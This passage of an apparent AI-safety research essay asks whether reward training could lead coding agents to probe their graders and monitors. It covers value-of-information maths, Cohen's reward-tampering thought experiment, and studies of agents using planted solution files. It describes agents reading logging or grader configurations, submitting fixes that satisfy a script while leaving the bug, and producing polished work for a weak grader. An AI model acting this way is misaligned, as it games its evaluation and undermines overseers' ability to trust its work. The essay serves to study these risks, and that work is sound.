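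The behavior may also continue after any reason for it is gone. In the type-error experiment by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, which did not use an information-gain reward, the trained agents kept opening the reviewer file even though its answer had been the same in every training episode.

### Facts that vary between environments

The objection is much weaker for facts that change between episodes. The grader's tests, for example, change because each new bug needs new ones. An agent may already know that a scoring script exists but not know what it will check this time.

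Other facts about oversight vary when developers train one agent in many environments. Kong and colleagues used eight simulated environments, five of them for training. In some, such as travel planning, the score depends on whether the final decision is right, while in others it is the total reward collected over the episode. However, the agent could probably tell from the prompt which environment it was in, so if it had learned each environment's scoring rule, it would have nothing left to find out about the scoring.

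An oversight fact keeps earning reward only if the agent can't predict it from the prompt but can discover it by acting. Training on repositories from many companies could meet both conditions. Some companies would log the agent's commands and others would not, and the agent could rarely tell which from the bug report in its prompt. If the two cases were equally common and the target included the logging setting, reading the configuration would earn a full bit in every episode.

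Information-gain reward could keep an agent checking whether a monitor is on even if the monitor is rarely off. Suppose it is on in nine out of ten episodes and the agent knows this. With a reward based on the log-probability of the true setting, reading the file earns 0.15 bits when the monitor is on and 3.3 bits when it is off, for an average of 0.47 bits. A cutoff like the one in *IG-Search*, equal to about 0.72 bits, would remove the smaller reward, so the agent would earn information-gain reward only when it found the monitor off.

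### Rewarding only task variables

The simplest remedy is to choose a target that includes nothing about oversight, such as the location of a bug or the answer to a question. Many developers of language-model agents already do something like this. *IGPO*, *CIGPO*, *IG-Search*, *A²TGPO* and *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* all use the correct answer as the target, so facts about monitors usually earn no reward.

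Even with a narrow target, the agent can still read unrelated files. Doing so earns roughly zero reward, so the agent mainly loses a turn, and a turn tends to be worth less later in an episode. In *IG-Search*, the average gain on multi-step questions was 0.91 for the first search, 0.68 for the second and 0.31 for the third. An agent that has found the bug and has turns left loses very little by opening the logging configuration.

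If developers punish useless searches too heavily, an agent may avoid searching altogether. This began to happen when Liang and colleagues applied negative rewards at full strength, and their agent's average accuracy fell to 39.1%. They therefore reduced negative rewards to a tenth of their size.

Sometimes the task requires the agent to examine oversight systems. If a customer asks why a log is missing entries, the agent has to read the logging configuration, and a reward for locating the fault should encourage that. Developers could leave such tasks out of training, but the agent would be less useful because programmers often work on logging systems and test scripts.

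A narrow target also does not stop an agent from looking into its grader to help it earn an outcome reward. Potential-based shaping, which Xie et al. use, does not remove this incentive. If reading the scoring script is the best way to earn the outcome reward, it remains the best policy after shaping.

The remedy works best when developers know the correct answer in advance, because they can then check whether each step brings the agent closer to it. In an open-ended research project, they may not know the answer or even which variables matter, so they would have a reason to reward learning more broadly.

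### Will developers add a curiosity drive?

Some people who work on AI alignment expect developers to give future agents a general curiosity drive, a reward for learning about the environment as a whole. They argue that agents will need one to train successfully in complex environments, as researchers have already found with video games in which points are rare. They also think such a drive would harm alignment, because an agent might put its curiosity ahead of what people want. For example, it might delay an urgent repair to the billing system to map the company's network.

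This argument makes the direct route more plausible, although it does not depend on oversight. If an agent is rewarded for learning about its whole environment, the reward also covers learning about a monitor in that environment. Developers could try to exclude monitors from the reward target, but they would have to list every file and behavior that might reveal something about training or monitoring.

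Current methods for language models give some reason to doubt the prediction. Most of those described here reward progress toward a known answer, and they improve performance without a general curiosity drive. In *IG-Search*, the narrow information-gain reward raised average accuracy from 40.3% to 43.0%. One likely reason these methods work without a curiosity drive is that language models already know a lot before this training begins. An untrained game-playing agent may press buttons at random for hours without scoring, whereas Kong and colleagues note that current language-model agents usually take at least some useful actions from the start. They therefore have less need of a reward just for trying new things.

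However, most of these experiments used short tasks with answers that developers could check, so they give little evidence about projects that last for weeks and have no agreed answer. Some researchers are also interested in broader rewards. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* proposes experiments with agents that have no shared external goal and compute their rewards only from what they observe. An agent's observations are not labeled as facts about the task or facts about oversight, so such a reward would not automatically exclude facts about oversight.

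Agents may also need a curiosity drive only temporarily. Once an agent is capable enough, it can seek information because it expects the information to be useful, just as a programmer reads a dull manual to get a job done. Developers could then remove the drive, perhaps without losing much performance. Without it, the agent would not study a monitor out of curiosity, but it would still have a reason to study its grader whenever it expected that to improve its score.

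## When knowing how it is graded helps an agent score higher

An agent can benefit from learning about its grader even when no information-gain reward covers the grader, because the knowledge may help it choose work that scores higher. Decision theorists call the size of this benefit the value of information. It is the best reward the agent can expect if it learns a fact before acting, minus the best reward it can expect without that fact:

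value of information = Σ p(x) × max E(reward | action, x) − max E(reward | action)

Here x runs over the possible answers, and each "max" selects the action with the highest expected reward.

### Two graders for one bug fix

Suppose the developers of the billing agent score 70% of its tasks with hidden tests. They score the other 30% with a style judge, a language model that rates how clear and convincing the agent's written report is. The agent has time either to fix the bug thoroughly or to make a quick patch and polish the report.

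| What the agent submits | Reward under hidden tests (70%) | Reward under the style judge (30%) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough fix | 1 | 0.4 | 0.82 |
| Polished report | 0.2 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Whichever suits the grader | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An agent that doesn't know how it is graded should submit the thorough fix, which scores 0.82 on average. An agent that does know can always score 1, so knowing raises its average score by 0.18.

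The value of learning which grader applies is zero if both graders score the same action highest. If the style judge gave the thorough fix 0.9 and the polished report 0.5, the agent would submit the thorough fix under either grader, so learning which one applies would provide about 0.88 bits of information without raising the outcome reward. The value is also zero if the prompt already names the grader and the agent believes it.

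Even a good guess about the grading removes most of the value of checking. If the bug report's wording makes the agent 95% sure that hidden tests apply, confirming this is worth only 0.03. If opening the settings file uses up working time worth 0.05, the agent does better not to open it.

More capable agents may also gain less from knowing which grader is used. An agent that could fix the bug and write a good report in the same time might score 0.95 under either grader, and knowing which one it faced would then add only 0.05. The incentive to find out is strongest when the agent has to choose which grader to score well under.

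### Finding the incentive in a causal diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes a test that requires no numbers. It uses a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Some nodes are facts about the world, one is the agent's decision, and at least one is the reward. An arrow from a fact to the decision means the agent sees the fact before it decides.

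To test a fact, we add an arrow from it to the decision. We then ask whether knowing the fact could still help us predict the reward if we already knew the decision and everything else the agent observes. The answer depends on the paths between the fact and the reward. A path is blocked if the agent already observes a link in a causal chain or a common cause along it. It is also blocked where two arrows meet at an effect, unless the agent observes that effect or one of its consequences. If every path is blocked, the fact has no value for any choice of numbers. Otherwise, it has value for at least some choice. Everitt and colleagues prove that no test based on the diagram alone can rule out more facts than this one.

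One example is a model that predicts university applicants' grades. The model has a reason to observe an applicant's high school, which affects the quality of their education and therefore their grades, but not their gender, which affects nothing in this invented case.

In the billing example, the grader affects the reward, so knowing about the grader may help the agent score higher. A monitor that only writes to a log doesn't affect the reward, so outcome reward gives the agent no reason to read the logging configuration. That changes if the developers subtract points for misconduct that the monitor detects. The indirect route therefore applies to graders in general, but only to monitors that affect the score.

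An agent can also respond to a fact it never sees. In the university example, race influences which high school an applicant attended, so the best predictions depend on race even if the model sees only the school. A coding agent could likewise use clues in the bug report to adapt to its grader without probing.

The diagram can't show whether the two graders favor the same action, because the arrows are the same either way. The theorem also covers only a single decision by an agent with the best possible policy, whereas a coding agent makes many decisions and training rarely finds the best policy. The test therefore identifies facts that might be worth knowing, but it doesn't predict that a trained agent will look for them.

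### Experiments on the source of reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would investigate where its reward comes from. In their thought experiment, a box displays a number that accurately measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. Everything the agent has seen so far is consistent with the reward being either the number on the box or the number the camera sees.

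Michael Cohen explains the argument's assumptions in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The first four assumptions lead to the experiment.

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would. Cohen compares this to playing a series of unfamiliar video games, where a good player soon works out what earns points in each one.
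2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. It would not run a test if it thought one hypothesis was a billion times likelier than the other and cared about only the next five rewards.
3. The agent considers both explanations reasonably plausible.
4. Experiments are cheap. For example, the agent could hold a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera.

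The reward would then match the number on the paper, so the agent would reject the explanation based on the box and have a reason to control what the camera sees. Probing requires only the first four assumptions. Cohen and colleagues' larger conclusion, that the agent would seize control of its reward, also requires that some plan for doing so exists and that the agent can defeat people who try to stop it.

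In the billing repository, one explanation would be that the agent earns reward for fixing bugs, and the other that it earns reward for any change the scoring script accepts. The agent could test which is right by submitting a change that satisfies the script but leaves the bug in place.

Developers would struggle to rule out the second explanation with training examples. One interviewer suggested holding paper in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards didn't count. Cohen replied that the agent could adopt a longer explanation, in which the reward is what the camera sees unless the developers have said otherwise.

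Cohen accepts that the third assumption can fail. For a chess program, "winning earns reward" is probably a much simpler explanation than one involving a computer on Earth that evaluates its games. But a coding agent already has to understand files, tests and scripts, so an explanation involving a scoring script adds little complexity. The assumption is therefore much more plausible for coding agents than for chess programs.

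### Would a trained agent plan for reward?

The second assumption is more doubtful, because training with rewards does not necessarily produce an agent that plans to get them. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and these need not include thoughts about reward. Suppose a robot earns reward for putting trash in a can. Training strengthens its ability to recognize trash and pick it up. The robot may later learn that a button controls its reward, but its training has given it no motive to press that button.

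Turner also points out that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, training favors agents that go to red objects as much as agents that seek reward. Similarly, if fixing bugs nearly always earns reward, training may just produce an agent that fixes bugs.

The essay concerns policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, that do not use a model of the environment. Most current methods for training language-model agents are of this kind. However, Turner had not yet analyzed training that starts from a language model. Such a model has already been trained on text about graders and rewards, so it may reason about them early in training, and reward can then strengthen that reasoning whenever it leads to a higher score.

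Turner's objection is also mostly about motives, and an agent can learn to open a scoring script out of habit, without wanting reward. But an agent with only this habit may not know what to do when the script is missing, whereas an agent that plans for reward could devise another test.

In his interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen says that an agent in an unfamiliar video game must treat some observation, such as the score on the screen, as evidence about what it should be doing. He also doubts that an agent could earn far more reward than any person unless it was trying to earn reward.

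Turner notes that evolution selected people for passing on their genes but did not make this their main goal. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and gets feedback only from real births, whereas a training algorithm with a model of the world can also test a policy in simulated situations. This reply is weaker for the methods Turner discusses, which have no such model. The dispute has continued in *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online discussion that cites the writer Gwern's view that many kinds of algorithms do optimize for reward.

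*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training makes models more responsive to what they believe about their graders. The researchers trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to write loops in Python, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. The other set reverses these preferences. If the copy taught that graders reward list comprehensions writes them much more often than the other copy, the model is siding with the grader.

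The researchers applied this method to models from several stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. The models sided with the grader more strongly in later stages, while their preferences among the other authorities changed much less. In another test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task. Whether it kept the promise depended much more on its beliefs about the grader late in training than early on.

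This is good evidence that training can make an agent more likely to use facts about its grader. It is weaker evidence on whether the agent would look for those facts, because the models got their beliefs from the documents without having to investigate. In a separate OpenAI result, awareness of graders rose only where the model had an incentive to use it, which fits the value-of-information account.

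### The cost of finding out

Even an agent that plans for reward should investigate its grader only if it expects to gain more reward from the answer than it loses by investigating. In the two-grader example, submitting a deliberately wrong fix to see how the grader scores it would give up an expected reward of 0.82. The knowledge is worth 0.18 on each later task with the same grader, so the experiment increases total expected reward only if there are at least five such tasks.

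An experiment that sacrifices much less is to submit the thorough fix, which is the best choice anyway, and look at the score. A score of 1 means that hidden tests graded the fix, and 0.4 means that the style judge did. But the billing agent's episode ends when it submits its fix, so it sees the score too late to use it on that task. Reading a settings file takes one command and gives the answer in time. For agents that work on one task at a time, the indirect route therefore favors looking for files over experimenting with submissions.

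Cohen agrees that a short horizon can defeat the fourth assumption, because an experiment then takes up a larger share of the time the agent cares about. Experiments can also do lasting damage. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study agents that are guaranteed to approach the best possible policy in any computable environment. Under an assumption about the real environment, such an agent explores so much that it ends up destroyed or incapacitated. A sensible agent would give up that guarantee and explore only when the likely benefit exceeds the risk.

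### When training cannot tell motives apart

Training may also fail to distinguish an agent that studies its grader from one that does not. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* considers a coding agent whose reward combines the number of tests it passes with a score from a reward model. Agents with different motives could all earn the maximum reward. One might want reward itself, while another might want long-term power and expect good scores to keep it in use. A third might have a collection of narrow habits, such as passing tests whenever there are any.

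The analysis gives two reasons why training might still favor attention to the grader. If some tests are wrong, an agent that tries to pass only the correct ones scores lower than one that passes them all. In an unfamiliar environment, narrow habits may not apply, but an agent that works out what the grader rewards can still do well. Training on many different graders should therefore strengthen general reasoning about reward, but if developers use only a few kinds of grader, a separate habit for each may be enough.

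Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is a simple goal that an agent can pursue without extra reasoning about how one goal serves another. This makes reward-seeking plausible, but simplicity alone does not show that training will produce it.

### What information-gain training adds

Outcome reward can give an agent an incentive to learn how it is graded. Information-gain training could strengthen that incentive by giving the agent practice at finding things out and, with some targets, by rewarding it for information before that information raises its score.

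Early reward matters because outcome reward often gives a weak signal. In the two-grader example, an agent that skips the settings file submits the thorough fix and earns 1 in the seven out of ten tasks with hidden tests, the same as an agent that reads the file. Training can therefore favor reading the file only in the other three tasks, and only if the agent then polishes its report.

An information-gain reward that counts what an agent learns about the grader would reward it for reading the grading file in every task, even before it knew how to use that information. Outcome reward could then teach the agent to adapt its work to the grader. But most current methods for language-model agents reward learning about narrower targets, so they usually don't directly reward reading the file.

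Practice could matter even with a narrow target. An agent that learns to find bugs efficiently gets better at thinking of possible explanations and choosing observations that distinguish between them. These abilities, which are the ones in Cohen's first two assumptions, would also make a grader easier to investigate. Suppose each command lowers the agent's score by 0.02 because it takes time. If an unskilled agent needs ten commands to find the settings file, the search lowers its score by 0.20, which is more than the fact would raise it. A skilled agent that needs only three commands has a net gain of 0.12.

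However, practice may also make the agent better at the task itself. It might then have time for both a thorough fix and a good report, and so have less reason to learn which grader applies. It could also learn to stop looking once it has found the bug. Nobody seems to have measured which of these effects is larger.

### Telling agents how they are graded

Developers could remove the incentive to probe by telling the agent how they will grade its work. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) suggests doing this in a trusted section of the prompt and always being honest there. If the agent believes these descriptions, developers could also change what it aims for by describing a new reward, perhaps without further training.

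This works only as far as the agent trusts the description. If the agent in the two-grader example is 90% sure that the prompt names the right grader, checking is still worth 0.06 when the prompt names hidden tests and 0.08 when it names the style judge. Redwood Research expects future AIs to learn continually from their interactions, so developers who lie about rewards will probably lose this trust.

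Højmark and colleagues taught beliefs through documents partly because models can be suspicious of claims in a prompt. But they also describe a model that was too easily swayed. When a user asked it for a random odd number and stray metadata described a grader that rewarded even numbers, the model answered "4". Only the developers should therefore be able to edit a trusted section, or other people could use it to redirect the agent.

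Even an honest description of the grader that the agent fully believes can make the agent's work worse. In the two-grader example, an agent that doesn't know which grader applies submits the thorough fix every time. If the developers tell it, the agent submits a quick patch and a polished report whenever the style judge applies. Its average reward rises from 0.82 to 1, but the share of bugs it fixes thoroughly falls from 100% to 70%.

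Redwood Research warns of "Potemkin work", which looks good where it is easy to check but may be poor elsewhere. The most direct remedy is a better reward signal. If the style judge also ran the code and gave the thorough fix the higher score, the agent would have no reason to find out which grader applied, and would submit the thorough fix either way. Such a grader is much harder to build for work like safety research, where mistakes may not be obvious even to experts. An agent given an accurate description of a weak grader would then know which mistakes it could get away with.

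## Whether a trained habit of seeking information carries over to new subjects

Suppose developers use an information-gain reward to train an agent to find the entry in a patient's medical records that explains their symptoms. They then ask it to find the invoice bug in the billing repository. The agent may carry over its skill and choose tests that quickly narrow down where the bug is. It may also carry over a motive, wanting to know things the task doesn't require, and read the logging configuration after it has already found the bug.

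Skill at seeking information makes an agent better at probing if it has some other reason to probe, while a motive to seek information could make it probe even where nothing rewards it. A motive is hard to tell from a habit, but either would lead the agent to keep seeking information that is no longer useful. To test whether such an agent seeks information about oversight in particular, researchers could compare how often it opens the logging configuration with how often it opens an equally irrelevant file, such as the color settings for the invoice template.

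Researchers have studied how information-seeking carries over between word games, simulated households and coding tasks. None of their studies measures whether it carries over to facts about oversight, so they bear on premise 4 only by analogy.

### Learning to ask good questions

Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Training a Generally Curious Agent* that skill at gathering information can transfer to unfamiliar tasks. Their method, PAPRIKA, uses ten groups of text-based tasks that require the agent to gather information over several turns. The tasks include twenty questions, Wordle, Battleship, Minesweeper, a murder mystery and simulated customer service.

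The researchers had a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attempt each training task 20 times, or 100 times for the code-breaking game Mastermind. They first trained the model to imitate successful attempts. They then trained it on pairs of attempts at the same task to prefer the one that succeeded in the fewest turns over one that failed or took much longer. The training used about 22,500 attempts and raised the average success rate across the ten groups by 47% of its original value.

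To test transfer, Tajwar and colleagues trained the model on nine of the ten groups of games and tested it on the tenth, leaving out each group in turn. In one group, a slot-machine game, the agent has 20 pulls to find out which machine pays best. The model's success rate in this game rose from 42.25% to 62.25% after training only on the other groups. The improvement on Mastermind was minimal.

Some of the improvement may come from following instructions more closely rather than asking better questions, because an answer in the wrong format counted as a failure in the games scored by a program, including the slot machines. But the model trained on all ten groups also needed fewer turns to solve its tasks, which suggests that it had learned to choose more informative actions.

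PAPRIKA does not reward agents for gaining information. It selects attempts by whether they succeed and how quickly, so agents learn to ask fewer unnecessary questions. Tajwar and colleagues define curiosity as gathering only the information a task requires, rather than everything an agent could know. The experiment therefore supports the view that skill at seeking information carries over to new subjects, but it gives no reason to expect that a desire for information does. If anything, PAPRIKA should teach an agent to leave the logging configuration alone when the bug it is fixing is elsewhere.

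### Skill that models already have

Even without special training, language models can be good at choosing informative actions. Sawyer, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments*, tested several models in a game called Feature World. The model sees objects with different colors and shapes, and one hidden feature, such as being blue, earns a reward. The model tries objects one by one to find one with that feature. It succeeds if it finds one within the number of steps the best possible strategy would need in the worst case.

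When a single feature determined the reward, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two versions of Gemini 2.5 matched or nearly matched the best strategy. When the reward required a combination of features, such as blue and cube, most models did much worse, and worse still as the researchers added colors. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed close to the best strategy throughout.

The models had more trouble using what they learned over a longer period. In Alchemy, a game in which players use potions to make stones more valuable, the hidden rules stay the same for ten rounds and then change. Without extra help, none of the four models improved significantly from the first round to the last five, although Gemini 2.5 Pro had less room to improve because it started out so well. When Sawyer and colleagues prompted the models to summarize their observations after each round, all except o4-mini improved significantly.

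In another test, the rules changed halfway through without announcement. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered when they had summaries and general information about the game, but their performance collapsed without this help.

If a model can already choose informative actions, as in these results, information-gain training may not make it much better at investigating a grader. These older models lacked a way to build up knowledge from one round to the next, which an agent would need to work out a company's grading rules over many bug fixes. Notes that the agent could reread would probably help more than better questions. Newer models are likely to be better at both choosing informative actions and building on what they learn.

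### Agents that ignored a planted solution

Being able to seek information is different from following up on a surprising discovery. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents follow up on such discoveries by placing complete solutions where agents would come across them. They used three benchmarks: Terminal-Bench (a wide range of command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Verified (real software bugs) and AppWorld (managing things like email and calendars through simulated apps). In the first two, the solution was a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, it was a command that the help page described as returning the complete solution to the task.

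On Terminal-Bench, three models came across the solution in 79–81% of runs. They used it in 37–50% of all runs, or 46–63% of the runs in which they had seen it. Opening the file could be enough to count as using it. On SWE-Bench, they used the solution in only 6–17% of all runs.

The gap was largest on AppWorld, where gpt-oss-120b saw the solution command in 97.54% of runs and called it in 0.53%. The prompt told agents to read the help page before they started, so the high rate of seeing the command is not a sign of curiosity. It is more surprising that the model rarely called the command, since doing so would have completed the task.

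Ignoring the solutions lowered the agents' scores considerably. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b completed 55.9% of tasks with a solution present, compared with 81.7% when prompted to run the solution file. An agent planning for the highest score would probably open such a file. For these models at least, this is evidence against Cohen's second assumption, that agents plan rationally and understand the value of information.

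Several conditions changed how often the agents used what they found:

- **Reasoning:** With more effort spent on reasoning, gpt-oss-120b's use of the solution on Terminal-Bench rose from 11% to 37% of runs. On AppWorld it stayed near zero.
- **Instructions:** A prompt that told agents to investigate every file raised use on Terminal-Bench from 23% to 37%. The 37% figures above already include this instruction.
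- **Tools:** Giving agents a dedicated file editor made them complete more software tasks but use the planted solution less often after seeing it. In one setup, the rate for gpt-oss-120b fell from about 18% to 9%.

The researchers also trained copies of a third model, Command A Reasoning, on successful attempts at different kinds of task. They conclude that curiosity does not transfer across domains. The table shows their results as shares of runs. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

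| Training tasks | Test | Saw the solution | Used it | Used it after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied command-line tasks | Terminal-Bench | 79.7% | 50.3% | 63% |
| Software bugs | Terminal-Bench | 72.9% | 47.5% | 65% |
| AppWorld | Terminal-Bench | 65.2% | 40.8% | 63% |
| Varied command-line tasks | SWE-Bench | 93.9% | 14.8% | 16% |
| Software bugs | SWE-Bench | 93.0% | 21.5% | 23% |
| Varied command-line tasks | AppWorld | 90.8% | 6.3% | 7% |
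| AppWorld | AppWorld | 98.4% | 3.7% | 4% |

Their conclusion is stronger than these numbers justify. On Terminal-Bench, all three copies used the solution about equally often once they had seen it, regardless of training. The copies with less relevant training differed mainly in coming across it less often. Training on software bugs did help on SWE-Bench, but that comparison uses only one training run per copy.

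The AppWorld rows support a narrower claim that training on one kind of task can make an agent less likely to look at anything unexpected. Over ten attempts at each AppWorld task, the copy trained on AppWorld used the solution at least once on 26.9% of tasks, while the copy trained on varied command-line tasks did so on 41.5%. The AppWorld-trained copy still completed more tasks on a single attempt, 44.2% compared with 34.5%.

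Engländer and colleagues tried three ways of training agents to use unexpected information. They selected training examples with curious first turns, removed files partway through a task and later put them back, and inserted misleading turns that the agent had to recover from. None of these made agents use the solution more often. All three relied on imitating examples, so we can't tell from them what a reward for information would have done.

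### Did the solutions look like cheating?

Perhaps the agents noticed the solutions but didn't use them because doing so seemed dishonest. Developers try to train models not to cheat, and a file called solution.sh looks like an answer key. If so, the experiment measured honesty as much as curiosity, and an agent that ignores a planted solution might still read a logging configuration.

To look for signs that agents deliberately avoided the solution, Engländer and colleagues had a model read the agents' written reasoning from runs in which gpt-oss-120b or GLM-4.7 saw the solution but never used it. It found no case in which an agent suspected a trap. Agents said they preferred their own approach in 0.2–4.9% of these runs and never mentioned the solution in 50–99.6%, depending on the model and benchmark.

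A model's silence about a solution file is weak evidence that it overlooked the file, because a model that has learned not to open answer keys might also skip one without comment. Changing the file's name is a better test. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 37.5% of runs when the file was called README.md and in 37.1% when it was called solution.sh. Programmers routinely open readme files, so a model that avoided the solution out of honesty should have used it more often under that name. Inattention therefore explains the Terminal-Bench result better than honesty does.

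The AppWorld result is less clear. The help page explicitly described what the command did, and agents almost never called it, even with the most reasoning. Honesty could be part of the reason.

GLM-4.7, gpt-oss-120b and Command A Reasoning were also not the strongest models of their time, and the effect of extra reasoning suggests that more capable agents would notice more. Search agents in other tests did exploit leaked answers.

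Even for these models, the result is evidence against only some kinds of probing. Engländer and colleagues suggest that training teaches agents to look for particular information and act on it, but not to notice information they were not looking for. Such an agent might pass over a scoring script that it sees by chance. The experiment does not test how well the agent would do if it were already looking for the script to find out how its fix would be scored.

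### Rewarding exploration directly

Ordinary task training can make agents explore less. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) placed agents in three simulated worlds, which involved household chores, science experiments and crafting objects from raw materials. The agents had no task except to find out as much as they could in 100 steps. The researchers measured coverage, the share of a fixed checklist of locations, objects and possible actions that an agent discovered.

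After training with an outcome reward, average coverage fell from 28.5% to 18.8% for Qwen3-4B and from 22.2% to 12.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. In one bedroom, an agent trained only on tasks declared itself done after a single step, without examining anything. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model that the researchers did not train, averaged 89.5%, so poor exploration is not a general feature of language-model agents.

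Ye and colleagues then rewarded exploration directly. For every five attempts at a task, the agent did one run with no task and was rewarded for its coverage in that run. In the same bedroom, an agent trained this way covered 87% of the checklist in 49 steps.

This reward is close to an information-gain reward that targets the whole environment, except that it counts checklist items rather than bits. It also makes the choice of target concrete, because the billing agent's developers would have to decide whether to put the logging configuration on the checklist. Even if they left it off, the agent might come across it while looking for other items.

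Some of what the agents learned while exploring freely also carried over to tasks that came with no instruction to explore. In failed attempts, their rate of information-seeking actions was 7.5%, compared with 1.0% for agents trained only on tasks. The agents trained to explore also repeated themselves less and recovered from errors more often.

However, this exploration was useful for completing tasks. After the mixed training, Qwen3-4B completed 77.2% of tasks, or 79.5% when it could explore first, compared with 73.9% after task training alone. Seeking information to recover from a mistake is a skill, so the higher rate does not show that the agents had come to want information for its own sake.

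The test environments were also similar to the training environment. Ye and colleagues changed the household world by moving objects, adding steps such as opening a closed container, and adding similar-looking distractors. The agents trained to explore lost less performance than the others, but the tests still involved household chores rather than an unfamiliar kind of environment, such as a code repository.

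Developers also have a reason to limit exploration training, because too much of it can lower task performance. Qwen3-4B completed 90.5% of household tasks when trained with five task attempts for every exploration attempt, but only 60.9% when trained with ten exploration attempts for every task attempt. A developer who tunes the mix for task performance will probably choose a modest amount of exploration.

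### Collecting more keys than there are chests

Older experiments on goal misgeneralization come closer to testing motive. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses the term for an agent that stays capable in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its developers rewarded.

In one of their experiments, an agent moves through a maze with keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up a key and earns a reward, but picking up a key earns nothing. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and collecting them delayed its reward.

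The agent had little reason to learn the difference in the training mazes. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which uses a similar maze, compares the real goal with one that rewards both keys and chests. In most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, both goals lead to nearly the same behavior. With 10 keys and 3 chests, an agent that values keys makes long detours.

Like the keys, information is useful for getting something else, and some of it is nearly always missing at the start of a training task. An agent trained only on such tasks might go on collecting information after it has enough.

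An information-gain reward could make this more likely. In the maze experiments, the agents came to collect unnecessary keys even though they were never rewarded for collecting one, and an information-gain reward is like rewarding them for keys too. The choice of target also matters here, because a narrow target is like rewarding only the keys that help open a chest, while a broad one is like rewarding every key.

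In an experiment closer still to the claim, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022, *Goal Misgeneralization*) gave the 280-billion-parameter language model Gopher ten example dialogues in which the computer works out a sum. Each sum had exactly two unknown variables, and the computer asked for their values before answering. Gopher then handled new sums with one or three unknowns correctly. But when given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", even though the prompt told it to give the answer once all the values were known.

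Gopher had learned to ask at least one question before answering, because none of its examples showed a case where no question was needed. However, it learned this from a prompt, not from reinforcement learning, and asking carried no penalty. Shah and colleagues also say that their definition of a goal does not require the model to want anything.

The analogy with probing has three weaknesses. First, a little variety in training can correct the problem. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a level, and it learned to run to the right and ignore the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced this behavior. Similarly, training on some bugs that need no investigation might reduce unnecessary searches.

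Second, the agents collected more of what they had already learned to collect. The surplus keys looked like the useful ones, and Gopher asked the same kind of question as in its examples. An agent that has learned to read too many medical records is doing something similar when it reads too many source files, but asking who is monitoring it is a much bigger step.

Third, the maze agents were small networks trained from scratch, whereas a language model has already been trained on a lot of text about when information is useful. This earlier training might help it learn the intended goal from fewer examples. It might also make transfer easier, since the model already treats source files, graders and logs as parts of one subject.

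### Searching too much

Current search agents are a more direct example of seeking information when it isn't needed. In *SAAS* (2026), agents trained with an outcome reward came to search by default, even for questions that did not require it. During training, the share of redundant search steps rose to about 50%. According to the paper, this happens because searching often helps with hard questions and the reward does not indicate whether a particular search was necessary.

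*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same problem in finished systems. The problem was worse in models that do complex reasoning and in deep research systems, which write reports after searching many sources. It also grew during a conversation.

Ye and colleagues found instead that outcome rewards make agents explore less, probably because the tasks were different. A search agent often scores higher when it runs another search, whereas an agent doing familiar chores gains little from opening every drawer. Outcome rewards seem to strengthen whichever actions tended to raise the score during training, and these may or may not include gathering information.

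An information-gain reward can reduce unnecessary searching. On simple questions, the agent that Liang and colleagues trained with such a reward searched less than one trained without it. A narrow information-gain reward may therefore weaken the habit that premise 4 requires. Anyone who expects these rewards to produce general curiosity has to assume that the reward has a broad target or that the habit continues after the reward is removed.

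### Choosing exploration at a cost

A good test of motive would ask an agent to give something up for information it does not need. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a simple test of this kind. The paper defines curiosity as a drive to explore beyond the assigned task or authorized scope, and treats it as one of five motives that could lead a model away from what people intend.

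The curiosity score is the average of two measures. The first is the share of 200 ambiguous requests for which the model asks a clarifying question. The second is the share of 150 multiple-choice questions on which it chooses to explore something unknown even though doing so would reduce safety.

Across 13 models, curiosity generally scored lower than the other motives: self-preservation, power-seeking, favoring AI over people, and telling users what they want to hear. Many models scored about 0.5 or more out of 1 on the last two. The researchers designed extra training for Qwen3.5-27B to correct every motive that scored above 0.3, but the training did not target curiosity because it scored no higher than that.

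The average is hard to interpret because it combines skill with motive. Asking what an ambiguous request means is usually right, and methods such as InfoPO train agents to do it. A model that always asked for clarification and never chose dangerous exploration would score 0.5, and so would a model that did the reverse. Only the multiple-choice questions test motive, and a model's answer to a written question may differ from what it does when given a command line.

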